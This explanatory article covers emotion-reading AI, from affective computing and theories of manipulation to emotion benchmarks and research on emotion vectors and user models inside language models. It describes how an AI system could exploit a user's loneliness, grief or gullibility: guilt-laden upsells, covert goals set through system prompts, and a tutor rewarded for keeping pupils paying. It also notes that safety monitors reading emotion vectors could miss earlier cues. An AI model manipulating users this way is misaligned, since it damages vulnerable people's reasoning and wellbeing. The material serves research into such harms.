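# AI systems that read emotional and social cues, and their use to manipulate vulnerable people

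## What emotion-reading AI is and what counts as manipulation

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that studies how machines can detect, respond to and influence human emotion. The field dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One part of the field, affect recognition, means inferring a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour. General-purpose chatbots now do this for hundreds of millions of people, mostly without having been designed to. The ability helps a chatbot comfort or teach people, but it can also help the chatbot, or whoever controls it, steer them when they are least able to resist.

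### From sensors to language models

In a 1995 report, Picard sketched a computer piano teacher that would follow a pupil's timing and phrasing and watch the pupil's face for interest, pleasure or distress. It would give harder exercises to a pupil who was interested and playing well, and would slow down and encourage one who was frustrated and making many errors. Picard reasoned that good teachers know frustration usually comes before quitting, so they step in before the pupil gives up. A subscription business would also want to know when its customers are frustrated and likely to quit.

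In the 1990s, reading emotion took special equipment. In *Affective Computing for HCI*, Picard (1999) described eyeglasses that sensed a furrowed brow, and a system that combined mouse clicks with two physiological signals to detect when a user was having trouble. The system did better than chance for 21 of 24 users. Another system used four physiological signals to identify which of eight emotions an actress was expressing, with up to 81% accuracy. That result came from one performer acting on request, and Picard acknowledged that the methods had difficulty with how emotional expression varies between people and from day to day.

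A much simpler program from the same group looks more like today's technology. It communicated through a text box, without a face, a voice or the pronoun "I", and offered sympathy and a form of active listening to 70 users with varying levels of frustration. Compared with two control conditions, the users' behaviour afterwards suggested a significant drop in frustration, without the program having to fix whatever had annoyed them.

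Today's assistants run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of human writing to predict what text comes next. What people write next depends on things like grief, flirtation, sarcasm and fear, so a model that predicts text well picks up emotional signals as a by-product. Voice is a partial exception, since companies are investing directly in better detection of emotion in speech, as Pillay (2026) reported for TIME in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*.

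A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a chatbot places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In training by reward, developers have the model produce many replies, score them (often with ratings from people) and adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more common.

Two-thirds of regular AI users turned to chatbots at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters, according to Collective Intelligence Project data from 70 countries cited by Pillay. Picard told Pillay that her field had developed the technology to help people flourish, and that companies were not using it in that spirit.

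Conversation also allows forms of influence that a billboard or television advertisement does not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every answer, and that a long exchange can influence a person in steps too small to notice. Humans do not review most of these conversations.

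### Manipulation and its neighbours

Influence is the broadest term, and most influence is harmless. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish several kinds in *Online Manipulation*, using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out late, so late shifts bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is using coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option, though the staff still understand why they comply. If she makes the threat without the authority to carry it out, she is deceiving them, because she has caused them to believe something false. A nudge is gentler and changes how options appear without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts healthier food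 at eye level.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness. In one of their examples, a person losing an argument with a partner casually mentions something the partner still feels guilty about, to wear down the partner's resolve. The person says nothing false, so manipulation doesn't require deception, though it often involves it. On this account, a nudge becomes manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

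Other philosophers object to the word "hidden". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle points to nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people ordinarily call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who knows about the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration. In their view, a person who gives in was either coerced by irresistible pressure or persuaded by a bad reason. This answer is less convincing for a distressed person than for a calm adult with time to think, because someone in distress may recognise a guilt trip and still be unable to disregard it. A chatbot that begs its user to stay is also acting openly, so a definition limited to hidden influence would not cover it.

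Noggle's own theory covers both kinds of case by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets the target to act against their better judgement. Noggle notes that this account of pressure may not convince everyone.

For language models, El-Sayed and colleagues offer a working definition that does not require hiddenness. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

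1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person believes, prefers or does.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to damage the person's independence in deciding, or the quality of the decision process.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a decision. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" broadly, to cover any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, whether by argument or by manipulation. Emotional exploitation is manipulation that uses a person's emotional state or need to influence them.

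An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to fear, but few people regard them as a trick. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. In 1996, Noggle proposed a rough test, which is whether the emotion suits the situation. Fear of a real danger passes this test, while guilt about closing an app at bedtime fails it. Applying the test still takes a good deal of judgement, because people disagree about which feelings a situation warrants.

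The other difficulty is whether manipulation must be intentional. Susser and colleagues hold that it must, which is natural when the manipulator is a person. Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones hold people longest. It could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person used them, even though nobody chose them. One might say that no manipulation has occurred, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies in the system or its designer taking no care over how the influence worked. A tester can avoid much of this dispute by using the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, which concerns what an output is likely to do to a person and doesn't require a theory of what the model intended.

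Attempting to manipulate someone is also different from succeeding. Showing that a person was manipulated requires evidence about their beliefs and choices, which is hard to get. Susser and colleagues therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, which an observer can judge from the strategy alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures attempts and success separately, using "propensity" for how often a model resorts to manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for how far an interaction changes what people believe or do.

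### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning, whatever they end up deciding. Outcome harm leaves the person worse off, for example poorer, sicker or more isolated. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. In their example, a system gives someone honest reasons to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

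*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the reverse case. A man who loves martinis worries about his weight and agrees that he should not spend the evening drinking. His friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays sober. He is better off by his own standards, but he would probably feel manipulated if he found out. The paper therefore treats damage to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices, as a deeper harm than the money that manipulation can cost people.

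Not everyone agrees that manipulation is harmful in itself. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose argument Noggle sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a manipulated person still makes a choice. She adds that much manipulation is benign, and that courtship would hardly be possible without it. Defenders of the autonomy view reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to reach their own goals, even when the choice is formally theirs. Courtship is also a poor model for a chatbot, because two people who are courting can read each other, while a chatbot's user learns very little about whoever is shaping the replies.

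Most people who think manipulation is wrong in itself still accept that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong, such as getting a terrorist to reveal where a bomb is. Selling a subscription is not important enough to do that.

A practical reason to watch the process as well as the outcome is that outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues add that technology companies have mostly written their rules around outcomes, such as self-harm, and have paid less attention to how a model influences users.

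### The case of a lonely user

Suppose that late on a Saturday, a user tells an assistant that nobody has called all week. The assistant infers that the user is lonely and suggests calling an old friend the user mentioned earlier. In a second version, it suggests a paid upgrade instead.

A reply can be tailored to a person's loneliness without being manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation alone, and they consider it part of good argument to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. They worry that personalisation makes manipulative tactics more effective. For instance, fearmongering works better on someone prone to anxiety.

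The suggestion to call a friend gives the user a relevant reason, which the user can accept or reject. Offering the upgrade is not manipulative merely because it costs money. The user can think it over if the assistant states the price, explains what the paid version adds and makes clear that this is a sales offer. The offer becomes manipulative if the assistant hints that it will miss the user, or presents the upgrade as a cure for being alone. Suggesting the call would also be manipulative if the assistant said that the friend must feel abandoned by now. The user might well call, and even have a pleasant evening, but out of guilt that the assistant had no grounds to cause.

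A harder case is an accurate, neutrally worded offer that appears on Saturday night because lonely people buy more then. This is manipulative by the standard of Susser and colleagues, because the reason for the timing is hidden and the timing targets a weak moment. It is less clear whether it meets the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, since the message itself contains no trick. Settling the question would require knowing why the system made that offer at that moment, which the transcript alone would not show.

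### Lasting and passing vulnerability

Vulnerability is a lasting condition or a passing state that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. Age, illness and disability are lasting or slow to change. Grief, a breakup or a sleepless night can make anyone vulnerable for a while, and loneliness may be either lasting or passing. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) singles out children, older people and people with mental health problems, and warns that a system which mirrors a user's feelings may exploit vulnerability whether or not anyone meant it to.

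Advertising came close to this before chatbots did. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt stressed, defeated or useless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the features it described were for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues discuss this episode and also imagine a ride-hailing app that urges drivers to stay on the road just as their bills are due. In both examples a temporary state adds to a more lasting one, youth for the teenagers and low income for the drivers, and the combination is worse than either alone.

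The two kinds call for different protection. A company can check a user's age, however imperfectly, and a legislature can write a rule for children. Neither can keep a register of people whose mother recently died, but the conversation may reveal the loss through what the user says or what time they say it.

### From cue to reward

Four steps lead from such a remark to a system that has learned to make use of it:

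1. Read the cue. A social cue is a signal in conversation, such as hesitation, a goodbye or a plea for reassurance, that tells the other party something about the speaker's state or intentions.
2. Form a picture of the user. This user model is whatever the system has inferred about the person, whether inside the language model or in a stored profile.
3. Choose a reply that suits the picture.
4. Be rewarded for the result. Replies that score well become more likely in later conversations.

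Picard's piano teacher would go through the first three steps. It would detect errors and a tense face, infer that the pupil was frustrated, and slow the lesson down. In a language model, the fourth step mostly happens outside any single conversation, when developers train the model or when a company compares two versions of a product and keeps the one that scores better. Their choice of what to score is therefore decisive.

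Repurposing keeps the first three steps and changes the aim. A developer can change the aim through the reward, and whoever deploys the model can change it through the system prompt, without retraining. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their experiments by giving a model a covert goal, an aim that comes from someone else and stays hidden from the user.

Suppose the piano-teaching program were rewarded for months of paid subscription instead of the pupil's progress. It would detect frustration and infer that the pupil was about to quit as accurately as before, so an engineer who examined only the part that reads emotion would find no difference between the two versions. But it might learn to keep the pieces easy and the praise generous, so that the pupil stayed pleased, kept paying and hardly improved.

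## How well AI reads emotion from text, voice and faces

Reading the cue, the first of the four steps, means estimating how a person feels from a message, a voice or a face. An AI system's accuracy depends on the signal it receives and on what researchers count as the right answer. Some tests compare a model's answer with what the person reported feeling, while others use the opinion of outside observers or the answer key to an invented story. Good results on one kind of test often don't carry over to another.

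### How systems label emotions

Emotion researchers mostly describe emotions using either categories or dimensions, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*. The best-known categories are the psychologist Paul Ekman's: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The dimensional approach places each emotion on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, also called activation, runs from calm to highly energised. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much control a person feels they have.

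Older emotion-recognition programs could give only the kinds of label they had learned in training. A multimodal language model, which accepts images or sound as well as text, converts each input into numbers that it can process alongside words. Because it answers in text, it can give a category, a valence score or a paragraph of explanation, depending on the question. In an ordinary chat nobody asks for a label, so any emotion the model detects stays in its internal activity and shows only in the reply.

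### Text

In a text chat, a model has only the text of the conversation to go on. Language models do very well on exam-style questions about emotion. In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, researchers at the universities of Bern and Geneva gave several models standard emotional intelligence tests, which ask, for example, what would plausibly make someone afraid. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* suggests uses in education, coaching and conflict management, but choosing the best of a few fixed answers is much easier than following a real person's mood.

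High scores may also reflect general ability. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, a set of 60 questions about how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. Models' scores on it closely tracked their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.97). The current version, EQ-Bench 3, instead uses challenging role-plays judged by a single language model.

For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) built FACET, a 480-item test in Chinese and English, and gave it to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The items cover perception (naming a feeling), cognition (predicting feelings, choosing a suitable response and grading the severity of a crisis) and interaction (replying to an upset user).

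In the perception test, a model had to choose from 62 emotion words and match the experts' answer exactly. In English, GPT-5 scored 60% when the speaker expressed the feeling openly and 32% when the speaker concealed it, and no model scored above 39% on concealed feelings. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. Exact matching gives grievance the same score as joy, so the low scores partly reflect the length of the list. Those models would have been right if the question had only been whether the colleague was unhappy.

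The models' scores varied more when they graded a crisis on a five-level scale than in the other cognition tasks. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77%, GPT-5 73% and GLM-4.5 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signals conflicted, for instance when someone complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

GPT-5 had the second-best average on perception and cognition in both languages, but its replies to upset users ranked last of nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then list several solutions. Kimi K2 was weaker at recognising emotions, but its replies ranked first in English and second in Chinese. Lv and colleagues therefore call emotional intelligence in these models fragmented. The reply rankings need some caution because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the nine models. The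 team chose it after comparing several candidate judges' assessments with those of professional counsellors, and it did not rank its own replies first.

### AttuneBench: real conversations

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the people having the conversation, whereas FACET's answer keys come from experts writing about invented people. Eleven American adults held 200 text conversations with chatbots on randomly assigned topics such as debt, siblings or breakups, without knowing which model they were talking to. They tagged changes in their feelings turn by turn, choosing from 20 words such as "nervous", "proud" and "ashamed". They also answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have liked it to do.

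At each turn, the participant then compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a second attempt it wrote after learning the participant's preferences, and one the participant had drafted. Eleven other models later read the transcripts turn by turn, without seeing what came next, and tried to predict the participant's tags, answers and choices.

Lubrano and colleagues scored the emotion tags with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the participant's labels that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. Suppose a participant tags a turn "upset" and "nervous", and the model predicts "upset", "ashamed" and "hostile". One of the model's three labels is right, and it predicted one of the participant's two, so the F1 is 0.4. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. No model scored above 0.278, even with partial credit for near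 misses such as "jittery" for "nervous".

The table orders the models by how often they picked the one of two replies that the participant preferred. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the share of yes-or-no questions about preferred behaviour on which the model's answer matched the participant's.

| Model | Exact emotion labels (F1) | Labels with partial credit | Preferred reply | Preferred behaviour |
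|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.646 | 0.767 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 0.637 | 0.774 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 0.138 | 0.263 | 0.598 | 0.797 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.136 | 0.276 | 0.560 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.141 | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.821 |
| Mistral Large | 0.137 | 0.227 | 0.517 | 0.827 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.251 | 0.512 | 0.791 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.133 | 0.278 | 0.503 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.138 | 0.265 | 0.470 | 0.799 |
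| Grok 4 | 0.135 | 0.269 | 0.461 | 0.779 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.106 | 0.257 | 0.450 | 0.817 |

The models scored low on exact labels, but people did only slightly better. Three annotators who did the same tasks for seven of the conversations scored 0.168 to 0.192. At picking the preferred reply, they scored 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, so the best annotator beat every model's overall average and the worst did no better than guessing. One annotator had been the participant in one of those conversations and, weeks later, correctly predicted 60% of their own earlier choices. Seven conversations are too few for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that the leading models are about as good at these tasks as a stranger reading the transcript.

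A model's score in one column is a poor guide to its scores in the others. Opus 4.7 came first at picking the preferred reply but last at predicting preferred behaviour, where Mistral Large came first. Across individual conversations, the correlation between picking the reply and naming the emotion was only 0.03. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that these are largely separate abilities. That is plausible, since it's possible to know that someone is upset without knowing whether they want advice or just want to be heard.

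Some of this independence may be noise, however. The models scored nearly the same on exact labels, people's answers are not fully consistent, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying skills are related. In the reply task, a model may also have gained points by recognising which text came from a person, since the participant had written one of the three replies.

Eleven people are also far too few to represent chatbot users in general, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. All were native English speakers in the United States. Most conversations lasted six exchanges or fewer, so the results don't cover months-long relationships with a chatbot. The ranking of models was reasonably consistent across participants, with one of the two Opus models coming first at picking replies for seven of the eleven.

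The small number of participants is a bigger limitation when comparing groups. With partial credit, the models averaged 0.310 on the feelings of participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 on the feelings of those with one. All eleven models showed this gap. It could mean that AI misreads vulnerable users more often, but the comparison is between six people and five, so the habits of one or two of them could account for much of the difference.

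### Voice

Speech adds pitch, pace, pauses and sighs to words. Older voice assistants lost most of this because they transcribed the speech and passed only the text to a language model. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so in principle they can detect that someone who says "I'm fine" is close to tears.

*HumDial-EIBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models that process speech use tone of voice as well as words. Speakers recorded single sentences in Chinese and English, sometimes in a tone that matched the words and sometimes in one that contradicted them. The models then chose among four interpretations, one of which followed the literal words. All eight did worse when tone and words conflicted. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in Chinese fell from 88% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in English fell only from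 70% to 62%. In another task, where the words also gave clues, Gemini correctly identified how a speaker's mood had changed over several turns 88% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that audio models still rely mostly on the words in speech rather than how they are spoken. Their speakers were acting from scripts, though, and nobody measured how well people do on the same recordings. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have been investing in the ability to interpret how people speak, so current systems may be better.

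### Faces and video

AI systems that read faces take a photograph or a series of video frames and usually output an emotion word or a rating. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the way researchers ask for it. The study used 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each one from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions. The team that created this collection had asked models to write out their ratings and concluded that the models did little better than guessing. One of the team's prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 more that it had not detected.

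Hallmen and colleagues asked models a separate question for each emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes". They measured agreement with a form of kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the five emotions that experts agreed about most, kappa between two experts was 0.468. Eleven models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out their ratings and 0.553 when the researchers used the probabilities. Using the probabilities, every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, but only one clearly beat the combined judgement of three experts.

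A model's written answer can therefore understate what the model has detected. A company that runs its own model can directly use the probabilities, which are hidden from an outside tester who sees only the chat.

The result is weaker outside those five emotions and those portraits. Across all 40 emotions, agreement between two experts was only 0.202. On 2,052 photographs of real people posing six expressions, using probabilities raised the models' average accuracy by three percentage points. *Chehre* (2026) tested six models on 2,111 videos of facial expressions and found that accuracy was still low. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which ran with its reasoning turned off.

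### Whether expressions reveal feelings

All of these face tests score a model against a displayed expression, which may differ from what the person felt. The generated portraits don't show real people. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial movements by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, had already concluded that a face alone is not a reliable guide to a feeling. The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that a scowl may only mean that someone is concentrating.

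According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, as Lv and colleagues summarise it, people construct emotions using concepts they learn from their culture. If so, there may be no universal set of categories for a machine to detect.

One reply is that the usual list of emotions is too short. In *Mapping the Passions*, also published in 2019, Alan Cowen and colleagues argued that expressions carry much more information than six categories can capture. That may be true of expression in general, but the experts' low agreement across 40 emotions suggests that longer lists don't help much with a still portrait. Hallmen and colleagues instead limit their claim to how observers rate an expression, not what anyone felt. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a company selling emotion recognition usually wants to know what someone felt.

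Systems that use more than the face can still misread what people feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the predictions of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' own reports. In one dataset of 273 unscripted monologues, speakers rated their feelings straight afterwards. A voice model agreed fairly well with observers about arousal (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with the speakers themselves (0.03). On valence, most models agreed with the speakers at around 0.3. Human observers did similarly, with no agreement with the speakers on arousal and 0.35 on valence. This suggests that accuracy is limited more by how much people reveal than by the quality of the software.

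The results were much better when the speaker was talking about something personally important. A language model working from transcripts scored 0.8 on valence for the most significant material in these monologues, while the models scored close to zero for the least significant. The same language model also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, so the exact figures need confirmation. Still, Barrett's objection seems strongest when a system has only a face to read, and weaker when someone is describing something important to them.

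### How much accuracy exploitation needs

Emotion detection can be useful to a seller even when it is too inaccurate for a therapist, who needs to know what a client feels and how serious it is. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are distressed, and a crude detector flags 60 of them along with 180 others. Three-quarters of its flags are wrong, which no clinic would accept. But wrong flags cost the seller almost nothing, and a sales message sent to a flagged user is two and a half times as likely to reach someone in distress as one sent to a random user, because one in four flagged users is distressed, compared with one in ten of all users.

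AttuneBench offers some evidence that a system can please people without identifying their feelings. In the 40 conversations where the participant's mood got worse, the models were least accurate at identifying feelings, scoring 0.195 with partial credit, against 0.287 where mood improved. Yet they were best at picking the preferred reply in these conversations, though the difference was small (0.558, against 0.529 where mood stayed level). Lubrano and colleagues suggest that people whose mood was falling had clearer preferences. A reply that someone prefers isn't necessarily bad for them, but a system designed to exploit people could use the same skill to tell them what they want to hear.

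If valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) is easiest to read when people talk about what matters most to them, as the finding about personal significance suggests, then a bereavement or breakup may make someone easier to read at the same time as it makes them easier to influence.

More precise emotion labels would still help with some tactics. Someone who wants to exploit guilt has to distinguish it from fear, and a companion app that consoles an angry user may annoy them. But users often say how they feel. A lonely user who writes that nobody has called all week has told the assistant what is wrong and how long it has lasted. Inferring emotion from that text falls outside the European Union's legal definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices.

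## How a language model represents the person it is talking to

A language model represents the user internally, in numbers that the user never sees. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. They describe each direction with a list of numbers called a vector. They also train probes, which are simple classifiers that use activations to predict one piece of information, such as whether a speaker is sad.

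### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a search for emotion directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain, they found the directions in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
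2. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. Each emotion got 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 in all.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. Whatever the stories have in common cancels out, which leaves what is distinctive about fear or pride.
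5. They ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and removed those directions from the vectors.

This gave one vector for each emotion word. To measure how active "afraid" is at some point in a conversation, a researcher calculates how far the activation there extends along the "afraid" vector.

An emotion vector might respond only to gloomy or cheerful words, so the team also wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers. The vectors must therefore be responding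 to what the dose means.

In a second version, the user feels great, has no pain left and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, the activity of the "terrified" vector does not clearly differ between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message, the vector is more active for the larger dose. The user is cheerful, so the vector reflects the danger of the situation and not the user's mood. An active emotion vector is therefore not always an estimate of how the user feels.

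Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used human-written Reddit comments instead of model-written stories. The arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated Anthropic's approach on two small models. The main axis of their emotion vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.76 and 0.83, close to Claude's 0.81. Correlations for arousal were weaker, at 0.45 or less compared with Claude's 0.66, and depended on which model had written the stories.

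In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) reproduced the core results in Gemma-2-27B before any training as an assistant. This supports the view that models learn to represent emotion by predicting human text. However, much of the arrangement of the emotion representations was already present in the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each token before it processes any context. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this and treat the arrangement as a sanity check. The painkiller test is better evidence that the model represents the situation, because the fixed meanings of words can't explain its result.

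### The present speaker and the other speaker

A language model has to distinguish the user's emotion from the one its reply should express. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts where the two should differ, such as one from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They compared emotion vector readings at the end of the user's message with those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and found almost no correlation between them (0.11). The readings at the marker correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

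The team then had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They extracted vectors from these dialogues for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's emotion. For any given emotion, the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, so a change along one hardly affects the reading on the other. A model can therefore represent a user as frightened and an assistant as calm separately and at the same time.

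The two sets of vectors correspond to the present speaker and the other speaker, rather than to the user and the assistant. The vector for a sad user during the user's turn was very similar to the vector for a sad assistant during the assistant's turn, and the pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent its user much as it would a character in any dialogue. While it writes a reply, the user is the other speaker. The other-speaker vectors also seem to partly encode how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion, which is useful both for comforting someone and for manipulating them.

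### No lasting record of feelings

People's words often don't show what they feel, as when someone who is grieving asks an assistant about train times. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that could detect a character's emotion throughout a conversation, whether or not it was relevant at that moment. They generated dialogues in which an introduction set the character's emotion and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. With 15 possible emotions, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

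| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These high scores come from dialogues of the same kind as those the probe was trained on. When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues, and they did not accept it as evidence that the model keeps a continuous record of a character's feelings.

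All the emotion vectors the researchers found were "local": they reflected whichever emotion mattered for the text at hand. The model can still use earlier text through its attention mechanism, which lets it look back at previous tokens. In one test, a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them with a word like "her". At that word, that person's emotion became active again, while the other person's stayed low. The researchers do not rule out a lasting record of emotions in a form their probe could not read. Either way, a safety monitor that checked the emotion vectors only at the latest message could miss a bereavement mentioned ten messages earlier, even though the model could still draw on it.

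### Reading and editing what a model infers

A user model covers more than emotion. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in several open-weight chatbots (ones that anyone can download and examine) that correspond to inferences about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further with a method that can both read and change a model's inferences.

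The paper defines a model's "belief" about a user as the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers when asked a multiple-choice question about that user. The belief may be wrong. The paper covers 13 attributes, including gender, education, income, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. Another is perceived emotional state, which has six options: neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

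The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation. The other, the student, sees only a question about the user, such as which income level is most likely. The student can learn about the conversation only through 128 numbers taken from the teacher:

Read: **v = Ah**

Write: **s′ = s + Bv**

Here **h** is the teacher's activation at the last token of the conversation, in one chosen layer. The matrix **A** compresses **h** to the 128 numbers in **v**, 1/32 of its original size. The student's activation is **s**, and the matrix **B** expands **v** back to full size so it can be added to **s**. Training leaves both copies of the model unchanged and adjusts only **A** and **B**, until the student's answers are close to those the model gives after reading the conversation.

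The 128 numbers in the compressed version held most of what a probe could find in the full activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 0.67 on the compressed version and 0.70 on the full activation, where 1 is perfect and random numbers gave 0.32.

To edit the model's belief about, for example, the user's gender, Holmov and colleagues averaged **v** separately over conversations where the model took the user to be male and those where it took the user to be female. They added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through **B** and counted how often its answer about the user flipped. For comparison, they tried random edits of the same size and ordinary steering, which applies the same method to the full activations.

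| Model | Edit through the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage is large for Llama and smaller for the other two models. The edits were also imprecise. Changing one attribute in Llama flipped its answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Trust in AI was among the easiest attributes to change in all three models, which matters because training can lead a model to single out gullible users.

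A flip is a change in how the model answers a question about the user, not necessarily in how it treats the user. Holmov and colleagues give only examples of changes in ordinary replies, such as travel suggestions that became cheaper when they lowered the user's inferred income. All three models are small by current standards, and more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts from a research collection rather than everyday chats.

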